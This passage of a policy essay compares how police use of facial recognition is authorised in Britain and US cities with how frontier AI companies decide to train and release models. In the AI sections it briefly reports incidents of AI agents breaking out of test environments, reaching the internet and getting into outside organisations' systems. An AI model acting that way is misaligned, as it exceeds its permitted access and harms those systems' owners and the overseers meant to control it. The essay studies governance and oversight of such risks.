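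He credits part of this to Geoffrey Marshall, a constitutional scholar who distinguished "subordinate and obedient" accountability from an "explanatory and co-operative" kind. Marshall had criticised the old case law in detail in a 1965 book. By 1978 he still preferred the explanatory kind for law enforcement, because he thought many liberal democrats would trust chief constables over elected politicians to be impartial. That was a judgement about Britain in the 1970s, and people in a country with a partisan police force and honest ministers could reasonably reach the opposite one.

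The Patten Report of 1999, which led to a new police service for Northern Ireland, built the distinction into its proposals. According to Muir, it argued that "no public official, including a chief of police", can be called independent in a democracy. The report replaced the term "independence" with "operational responsibility", under which the chief constable answers for enforcement decisions to a Policing Board of elected and appointed members. The Board also sets the budget and the priorities for the next three to five years.

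Explaining a decision afterwards works well when the mistake can be corrected. After a wrongful stop, for example, police can apologise, pay compensation and improve training. A later explanation is much less useful for the release of an open-weight model, which is hard to undo, so Patten's design suits police use of AI better than the release of new AI capabilities.

Stenning lists six kinds of decision to work out how far police independence should extend: resources, organisation, general policy, priorities, deployment, and the conduct of a particular operation. Facial recognition involves nearly all of them. For example, buying camera vans is a resource decision, deciding who may go on a watchlist is general policy, sending a van to Croydon is deployment, and stopping a man whose face the software has matched is part of a particular operation.

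Stenning finds the line between deployment and particular operations the hardest to draw, and cameras make it harder because parking a van outside a political rally determines whose faces the software scans. Denning's reasoning gives strong grounds for keeping ministers out of decisions about where to park the van and whom to put on the watchlist. But it gives almost no grounds for letting the police write the general policy, because a rule such as "no one goes on a watchlist for an unpaid parking fine" applies to everyone alike.

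### Who can dismiss a chief constable

Since 2012, voters in most of England and Wales have elected police and crime commissioners, who set local priorities and can appoint and dismiss the chief constable. Under the Policing Protocol, commissioners must respect the chief constable's operational independence. The power of dismissal is in tension with that independence, because a commissioner who can dismiss a chief constable over one decision has some control over later decisions.

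The High Court dealt with this in 2017. David Crompton, the chief constable of South Yorkshire, had issued a press release after the inquest into the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, in which 97 Liverpool fans died. The release referred to "other contributory factors" besides the actions of the police. Politicians and bereaved families saw this as another attempt to avoid blame, and the commissioner, Alan Billings, suspended Crompton and later called on him to resign.

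The judges found that Billings had acted unreasonably and disproportionately. A commissioner may remove a chief constable over an operational decision only if it was unreasonable given the options available, not merely because the commissioner disagrees with it. The court also held that a commissioner needs cogent reasons to reject well-argued advice from the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, the head of the police inspectorate. This is close to the reverse of Feaver's principle for the armed forces, since the police chief has the right, within reason, to be wrong, and the elected politician has to accept it.

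The Police Foundation's *Police governance* argues that Parliament never intended to let elected commissioners remove chief constables only for unreasonable decisions. A reasonable decision can still damage public confidence in the force or conflict with the priorities voters chose, and the think tank would let a commissioner act on such grounds if they were properly evidenced. It has a point, since a commissioner limited to unreasonable decisions does roughly what a court could do. But a commissioner under pressure from an angry crowd would also cite public confidence.

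The next big dispute involved an AI error. In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, after advice from West Midlands Police. The force's assessment cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place, an error produced by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from a web search and corrected this only in January 2026. The Chief Inspector found wider failings in how the force had gathered and presented its evidence. On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford.

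The Home Secretary could not dismiss Guildford. Parliament had taken that power from Home Secretaries in 2011 and left it with the commissioners alone, as the Home Office's *Home Secretary to introduce power to sack chief constables* (2026) explained the same day. Guildford retired two days later, before the commissioner had reached a decision, so her statement had much the same result as a dismissal. Still, the complaint against him concerned misleading evidence and wrong answers to MPs, which a chief constable should have to answer for, and nobody had told his officers whom to arrest.

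The episode also shows a gap in any scheme that authorises named technologies one at a time. A force can require a senior officer's signature before a facial recognition van goes out, but that procedure is unlikely to cover an employee who asks an AI office assistant a question.

Mahmood plans to restore the Home Secretary's power to force the suspension, resignation or retirement of a chief constable for poor performance. The UK government's White Paper on policing, published later in January, limits the power to "the most extreme cases of leadership failure". In the Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, *Police Reform White Paper Debate*, 2026), one MP asked whether this would politicise policing, and asked the government to imagine a future Home Secretary it disliked holding the power.

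The worry is especially relevant to AI, because the same White Paper praises forces that have adopted live facial recognition, criticises slower uptake elsewhere, and promises national targets and minimum standards. A chief constable who refused to use the technology because it seemed too risky would be defying the minister who could remove them. Refusing one tool should fall well short of extreme failure, but a chief constable might adopt the technology anyway rather than risk dismissal.

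Targets can also affect individual cases without anyone giving an order. *Policing White Paper*, a response by the law reform group JUSTICE, reports that arrests rose by 52 per cent after Manchester's chief constable made them a priority, while charges rose by only 30 per cent. JUSTICE suspects that officers were making arrests to meet quotas. Because a police chief set that priority, the example isn't evidence about politicians in particular, but it does suggest that whoever sets the goals has some influence over who gets arrested.

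Mahmood called commissioners a "failed experiment", and in 2028 their work will pass to mayors or to boards run by elected council leaders.

### Facial recognition under the police's own rules

Police forces in England and Wales have been trialling live facial recognition since about 2015, although Parliament has never passed a law specifically about it. Big Brother Watch complains in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology spread across police forces without one. The forces relied on their general powers to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law.

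Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition after its cameras scanned him in the street and at a protest. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. Human rights law allows the police to interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", meaning under rules that people can find and understand and that prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges found that the force's policy left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One watchlist category was people about whom the police simply wanted intelligence. They also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

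Bridges won only in part. The judges found the force's use of the cameras on him proportionate, and they did not require an Act of Parliament. A clearer policy, written by the police, could provide the missing legal basis.

So the police wrote clearer policies. Under national guidance from the College of Policing, the profession's standards body, a superintendent or more senior officer normally decides whether to deploy facial recognition, though a more junior officer can do so in urgent cases. A superintendent typically runs a police district or a large department, and is neither elected nor independent of the force.

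The Met adopted its current policy in September 2024. Officers may use the cameras only where crime or missing people are concentrated, where intelligence suggests a wanted person will turn up, or to protect major events and important sites. Before every deployment, they must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting. The software deletes the facial data of anyone it does not match.

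Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy in court. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Carlo argued that the cameras deter people from joining demonstrations.

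The claimants lost in April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court found that the new policy did not have the faults that judges had found in Bridges's case. It said who could go on a watchlist and where cameras could go, and it required authorisation "at senior levels". The claimants objected that the police could pick crime hotspots partly by "operational experience". The judges replied that this meant the force's collective, evidence-based experience, "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of one officer, and that the public would expect specialists to use it. This is the best argument in the judgment for professional sign-off, because a minister or councillor would know less about where robberies happen and would have more reason to think about votes.

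The ruling is narrow. Page, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, describes the case as the second major court challenge to the technology in England and Wales and examines the ruling's limits. The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use facial recognition. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a separate claim under equality law. The judges stressed that they were not deciding on the merits of the technology. The claimants planned to appeal, as Starkey (2026) reported on the day of the ruling in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

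The two cases reveal a problem with relying on Denning's formula, because an officer who answers only to the law is less constrained when the law is less specific. The police had written most of the specific rules on facial recognition, and the courts checked whether those rules were clear and prevented arbitrary decisions. The Met decided how much intrusion London should accept in return for arrests, and no court or legislature has reviewed that choice as a whole. Technical settings, such as how close a resemblance counts as a match, raise the same problem.

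### What the government decided in November 2026

The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025 and announced its decisions on 4 November 2026. The main sources are the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) and an accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The table compares who decides now with who would decide under the plan.

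| Decision | Now | Under the November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the police may use the technology, and for what | Each force, under general laws | Parliament, through specific powers and duties in a statute |
| Detailed rules | Each force's policy, with national guidance | The government, in a statutory code written in consultation with a new regulator |
| Whether the software is accurate and fair | Forces, with some independent testing | Independent testers; who sets the pass mark is unclear |
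| Whether to deploy on a given day | A senior police officer | Apparently still the police |
| Whether to stop a force that breaks the rules | A court, if someone sues | A court, including at the regulator's request |

The police would therefore keep the part of the decision that Denning's reasoning protects best, but lose much of their freedom to write the general policy. The plan resembles Patten's idea of operational responsibility, although a national regulator would do the checking instead of a local board with elected members.

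The regulator will have limited powers. It will monitor forces, advise on standards and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies. In extreme cases it will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. It apparently will not approve deployments in advance, so only the police will be able to refuse one beforehand.

The statute would require the use of facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led". Officers could deploy cameras only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area, a condition that would nearly always be met in central London. The statute would also need to define "wanted". The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. The police may well have had good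 reasons to check on the other 79, but it is not obvious that these people were wanted.

As an example of a limit she expected, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* that she would not want facial recognition used to find her over an unpaid parking fine. Nearly everyone would agree, but Parliament will find it harder to decide whether police should use it to find shoplifters, people who have missed a court date, or protesters with a record of blocking roads.

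Police figures mostly welcomed the plan. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, said a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, was reassured that a police officer would still make the final decision about each match. That safeguard gave Thompson only limited protection. Officers did not arrest him after the software's mistake, but they did stop him and keep questioning him.

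William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He supported the direction of the plan but found it short of detail. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the regulator will have enough money and expertise. It also asks who will determine "the efficacy and acceptability" of each use of the technology. This involves setting the limit and judging a system against it, two of the four acts that make up authorisation, and the government had yet to assign either clearly. The split between statute and code matters too, because a government can usually change a code much more easily than an Act.

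Civil liberties groups had wanted a law for years and objected mainly that the government was expanding facial recognition before passing one. In January, with the consultation still open, the White Paper announced a large expansion, which Liberty (2026) said undermined the consultation. The Home Office has also spent £11 million on tripling the number of camera vans. When the government promised a framework in May, Liberty welcomed it but said that safeguards should have come before the cameras. The Scottish government, by contrast, intends to make sure that police use would be lawful before any deployment starts, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

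In England, ministers paid for the vans and told reluctant forces to catch up. Giving ministers the final say would probably have led to more facial recognition. The expansion therefore weakens the common assumption that professionals push for risky tools and elected officials restrain them.

None of the November plan is law yet. The government announced a Police Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for ministers to introduce the bill in Parliament, and they do not seem to have done so by early December. *What is Before Parliament?* (Ghazi, 2026) explains that a session usually lasts about a year and that unfinished bills lapse unless the Commons agrees to carry them over. This session began in May, so a large and contested bill might well need to be carried over. On 25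 November the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into how forces use new technologies and whether they bring the promised benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). Until an Act passes, the police's own policies remain the main specific rules.

### Elected councils with a veto

In January 2023 the council of Newham, an ethnically diverse borough in east London, voted unanimously to suspend live facial recognition until there were safeguards against discrimination. Computer Weekly reported that the Met and the Home Office said they would carry on regardless, and the council had no legal power to stop them.

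In some American cities a vote like Newham's would have been binding. More than a dozen cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, have passed ordinances on police surveillance, many of them based on a model that the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2016. In the usual version, the police must publish a report on a technology's likely effects and a proposed policy for its use. The elected council must then hold a public hearing and vote before the police may buy or use the technology. The police must also report every year on how they used it.

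American law barely recognises the doctrine of police independence, as Stenning found, which makes such ordinances easier to pass. They also need not conflict with Denning's reasoning, because councillors vote on a technology and its rules without seeing the names on a watchlist. The risk of favouritism returns if councillors start to approve individual deployments.

There does not seem to be a reliable national count of how often councils refuse police proposals, as research on the ordinances has tended to compare their wording or follow a single city. Outright refusals appear to be uncommon. In 2023, for example, San Diego's council approved cameras and number-plate readers on street lights although the city's privacy board had advised against them. A low refusal rate could mean that councillors approve whatever the police ask for, or that the police drop or rewrite proposals that would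 fail. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the police decided not to propose, and that leaves much less of a record than a vote.

In 2019 San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors went further than refusing a single request and banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The board was less cautious in November 2022, when it voted under a state law that requires elected approval of military-style police equipment. It agreed that officers could use remote-controlled robots to kill people in extreme emergencies, then reversed the decision after a week of protests. Voters could see who had approved the robots and put pressure on the supervisors, which would have been harder if a police superintendent had given the approval. But people protested only because the proposal was alarming and easy to understand, and a change to the rules for a watchlist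 would be unlikely to provoke the same response.

In 2022 the New Orleans council allowed the police to use facial recognition only to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, and with safeguards. Journalists reported in 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from a camera network run by a private non-profit group. The police's reports to the council did not reveal the practice. For a council's veto to work, someone with access to police systems needs to check that officers keep to its terms. The British government wants to give that job to its new regulator.

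## The case for the developer's own experts

The main reason to leave the decision with a frontier AI company's own staff is that they watch the model during training, know which tests it failed and can change or withdraw it. Anyone outside the company depends on its reports. The New Orleans council depended on the police in the same way, and it missed two years of live alerts because it saw only what they reported.

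### Knowledge and speed

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Only Anthropic could have started that search, because it held the transcripts.

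Developers can also act before anyone else knows there is a reason to. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale in April 2026, almost two months before the executive order on frontier models. When the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 taken offline in June, only the company could carry out the order within hours.

Wang calls the resulting position "frontier-provider sovereignty". It holds that the company building the most capable models should have unusually strong power over their release, because it sees their dangers first and can hold back a model whose dangers its customers would discover too late. Wang finds the position in Anthropic's release policy and in a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The label overstates what Amodei wants. His essay calls for technical testing and auditing, with releases blocked or reversed if a model falls short, and Anthropic has said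 that the government should be able to block them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment.

Wang distrusts the concentration of power over AI in a few companies that disclose less than they used to. The main objection is that developers have "authority without consequence", but this applies differently when a developer releases a dangerous capability than when a bank uses its own AI agents. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer most, and they have no more control over the model's customers than over its developer. The objection therefore supports giving a say to someone who represents the public.

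Developers bear some of the cost of a bad release, through lawsuits, lost customers and nervous investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and the worst accidents could cost other people far more.

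### Who signs off at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out an unusually detailed procedure. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how a Preparedness Team measures dangerous abilities and reports to the advisory group, with a fast track for urgent findings. The board can veto the leadership's decisions.

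OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, adds the condition that OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. Otherwise, staff record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when tests could not rule that out.

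The two frameworks set different thresholds for harm. The one written to meet legal requirements covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework applies only to harm that kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set this threshold high to concentrate attention on the worst risks, and that other safeguards deal with lesser harms.

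Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Wang summarises as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approval, with outside review in some cases. The 2025 version gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, chooses some of the directors. It can therefore influence who runs Anthropic, but it does not rule on individual models.

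The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance committee to accept a *safety case* before a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability goes on general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework does not name the committee's members.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
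|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Preparedness Team | Company staff | Company staff |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers; outsiders in some cases | Safety specialists and internal councils |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
| Who can veto | The board | The board, through its general power over executives | The councils; above them, Google's executives |
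| Who can dismiss the assessors | Management | Management | Management |

None of the three seems to have published a rule that protects its assessors' jobs. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, one of the laws behind OpenAI's newer framework, forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. That protection is less useful to an employee whose team is dissolved in a reorganisation.

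### Astra, safety cases and the November pauses

The hardest case for OpenAI's procedure came in 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach that level. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

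The announcement is decent evidence that in-house experts can be candid, because OpenAI gave its highest danger rating to a product it wanted to sell. It is weaker evidence that they can refuse to release a product, since OpenAI defined the rating, judged that Astra met it, decided which safeguards would be enough, and has since released the model. Each judgement may have been right, but the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree with any of them.

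OpenAI then extended its reviews to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Full safety cases remain an aspiration, because a model's behaviour at each new level of ability is harder to predict than an aircraft's.

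OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, with a review between stages. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The earlier reviews cover internal testing, when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

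Twelve days later Amodei announced a different kind of pause in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would not put any new frontier model on general release until its filters against misuse had improved. It would also delay the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

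So a developer can hold back its own release while its competitors carry on, which sceptics of self-regulation often doubt. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and no outsider has a right to object. The problem Kydland and Prescott identified with government promises applies here too, because the pause will be hardest to keep when a model is finished and a rival has just released a better one.

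### Caputo's protected safety teams

In 2024, Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, identified a weakness in these arrangements. OpenAI's chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after only consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, so the group had little time to build up experience, and its members had no protection against removal. If the Preparedness Team found a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to keep the chief executive in check, but it depended on information from people the chief executive had chosen.

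Caputo proposed giving safety teams protections like those of independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whose money does not come from Congress. The teams' members would be protected from removal, and the company's board would have to ratify their appointments. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. They would report directly to the board or a similar body.

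Caputo admits this would slow decisions and take money from useful products. He also thinks companies would still need outside regulation, and that democratic oversight is the better way to serve the public. He would insulate company staff because a company's aims diverge from the public's in a way that a government's, at least in principle, do not.

The Supreme Court has since removed most of the protections that Caputo wanted to copy. But its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* rests on the president's constitutional power over the executive branch, so it doesn't stop a company from protecting its own employees. OpenAI could therefore give its safety staff more job security than Congress can now give most regulators. However, a company can usually repeal its own rules, and it would be most tempted to do so when the safety team was blocking something valuable.

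The separate fund also solves only part of the money problem, because staff at AI companies often own shares. OpenAI was valued at $150 billion when Caputo wrote, and two years later it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. An adviser who delays a major release may reduce the value of their own shares and their colleagues'. Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would remove that conflict, but it would make them expensive to hire.

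### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI had already tried a more drastic form of insulation. A non-profit board controlled the company, its directors were supposed to put the mission before profit, and investors had no power to dismiss them. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

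This counts against Caputo's proposal, because the directors had better formal protection than he wanted to give the safety teams. They lost anyway, since a board has little left to govern if the company loses its staff and its main investor's support. A safety team with guaranteed jobs could face the same threat from colleagues whose shares would gain value from a launch.

The episode is an imperfect test, though. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the board was not trying to stop a dangerous release. Employees who would walk out over the loss of their chief executive might accept a month's delay to a model. The directors were also badly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Staff who reported directly to the board could have told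 it beforehand, and the crisis supports this part of Caputo's plan most.

Caputo wrote that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left after the old board departed. In October 2025 the company completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a business that may weigh a public purpose against profit, with the non-profit still in control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions, including that the Safety and Security Committee would stay with the non-profit and could require safeguards, up to halting a release.

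That veto is more usable than the power the board had in 2023, because the committee can stop a model without dismissing anyone. The committee does not seem to have publicly stopped one so far, and it depends on what staff report to it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The veto could not have helped if those warnings never reached the committee, but if they did, the committee should explain how it responded.

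### The White House Accord

That report came out on 29 September 2026, the day President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a short safety document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

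| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Formed by 31 December |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December; no date for finishing |
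| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord does not give anyone in these four layers the power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it must ensure that problems get fixed, and a company's board can normally order its managers to hold a product back. But directors had that power before the accord. If the auditor tells the committee that the controls are failing, the committee can still choose to do nothing.

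The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company's standards are internal, and each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that served investors badly when bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that has already shown, with Fable, what it can do to a developer. That threat may well make the companies comply, but it comes from the government's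 other powers and has little to do with the auditors.

The wording is also least firm about the directors' role. The companies say only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### OpenAI and the question of who can say no

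In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues published a stricter test, which requires every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has done neither can meet the last requirement by admitting it.

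OpenAI is a good company to test because it has published so much. It does only moderately well on the first question, because its procedures assign decisions to "OpenAI Leadership" and to committees, while the test requires a person whom others can question afterwards. The proposal also calls for a record of each challenge, made before the decision, and the name of anyone who overrode it. A supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary that protected junior staff who had objected. This would show the public either who had dismissed the warnings described in the New York Times or that the report was wrong.

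Developers have recently offered better access for outside checks. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is much better access than testers usually get in the weeks before a launch. But OpenAI describes their task as evaluation, which does not include a right to hold a model back.

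OpenAI's case is strongest on the power to stop, which it has used at some commercial cost. In November, the company disclosed that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. However, OpenAI both ordered the halt and decided when it should end. The halt also applied to training rather than to a release, so the committee's power to halt a release is still a claim.

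Most of the numbers are missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative one is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, because a company where challenges work may seldom need an emergency stop. OpenAI does not seem to publish that figure, or how often its leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. For the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues also want to know how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. They want a threshold fixed in advance at which work stops, which they compare to the way stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast. OpenAI's safety documents for training runs could supply such a threshold, but the company was still working on the framework for them in September.

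The first proposed step is for the developer to publish the names and numbers, because it could do so next week without asking permission or slowing its research. Letting an outsider stop a release would require a contract or a law.

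## Is the decision technical or a choice of values?

The strength of each of these cases depends on what kind of decision a release requires. If the decision depends only on facts, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network, the people who know most should make it, and the only remaining dispute is whether they should work for the developer or for an agency. If it also depends on how much danger to accept, and for whom, knowing more about the model doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide. Dahl thought decisions about nuclear weapons were of this second kind.

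### A release with numbers attached

Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth 2 units and might cause one harm worth 500. On average, the release is worth making if the chance of the harm is below 2 in 500, or 0.4 per cent. Evaluators test the model and report that the chance is between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

| How the decision-maker reads the evidence | Chance of harm used | Average net benefit | Decision |
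|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the release is worthwhile | 1% | −3 | Refuse |
| Take the ordinary average of the two ends | 0.55% | −0.75 | Refuse |
| Take the geometric average | 0.32% | +0.42 | Release |
| The government must show that the release is not worthwhile | 0.1% | +1.5 | Release |

The evaluators have done their job, but their report is compatible with either decision, so whoever sets the burden of proof decides the case. Averaging the two ends of the range doesn't avoid the problem, because the ordinary average and the geometric average (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) lead to opposite decisions. The geometric average is a reasonable choice when a range spans a factor of ten.

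Better evidence could still settle the matter. If more testing narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 1 per cent, the answer in every row of the table would be "refuse", and nobody would need to argue about the burden of proof. Defenders of expert control can fairly say that evidence can settle many cases, and that a product such as a spelling checker doesn't need parliamentary approval. But the disputed releases tend to be those close to the threshold.

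However, the 2 and the 500 are value judgements rather than test results. Somebody had to put repaired software, stolen savings and deaths on one scale. If they had valued the harm at 150, the limit would have been 1.3 per cent and the decision in every row would have been "release". At 3,000, the limit would have been 0.07 per cent and every decision "refuse". They also had to decide whether harm to foreigners counts in full, and whether benefits to a company's customers can make up for harm to hospital patients who never bought anything from it. Using averages is also a choice, because it leaves out the aversion to catastrophe that Dahl described.

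### Whether evaluators can leave values out

A defender of experts might accept all this but reply that the values lie outside the science. Evaluators would supply the range, and somebody else would choose the 2, the 500 and the burden of proof. The *argument from inductive risk* is that scientists cannot separate the science from the values so cleanly.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

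Heather Douglas, also a philosopher, found the same kind of judgement earlier in the process. Her *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls a borderline slide cancerous risks supporting needless regulation, and one who calls it harmless risks leaving people exposed to a poison. AI evaluators also face borderline cases. If a model completes nine steps of a break-in and needs a hint for the tenth, the evaluator has to decide whether to record a success, a failure or something in between.

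Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let the people who have to act combine it with their own values. He added that a single verdict could not serve every user, since a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children.

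Rudner had anticipated this move and argued that anyone who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Gregor Betz, a later defender of Jeffrey's position, replies in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can hedge their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. "Between 0.1 and 1 per cent" is one such hedged claim.

Jeffrey and Betz are right about the last step, and their position is good advice for evaluators. An evaluator who reports "safe" hides a judgement about acceptable risk that a range of probabilities would leave in the open. Hedging works less well at earlier steps. An evaluator who included the uncertainty from every borderline call might report a chance between 0.001 and 20 per cent, which would be honest but useless. To get a usable range, evaluators have to dismiss some doubts as too small to mention, and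 which ones they dismiss depends partly on which mistakes worry them. This is a reason to make them publish their conventions, but not much of a reason to give them the whole decision.

### Where to set the match threshold in police face searches

British police have faced this choice using software whose error rates have been measured. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody on the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar two faces are and returns the photographs that score above a *match threshold*. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

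The table is based on the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test that the Home Office commissioned from Britain's national measurement institute. Researchers used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The false-match columns give the share of searches that returned a match even though the person in the picture was not in the database.

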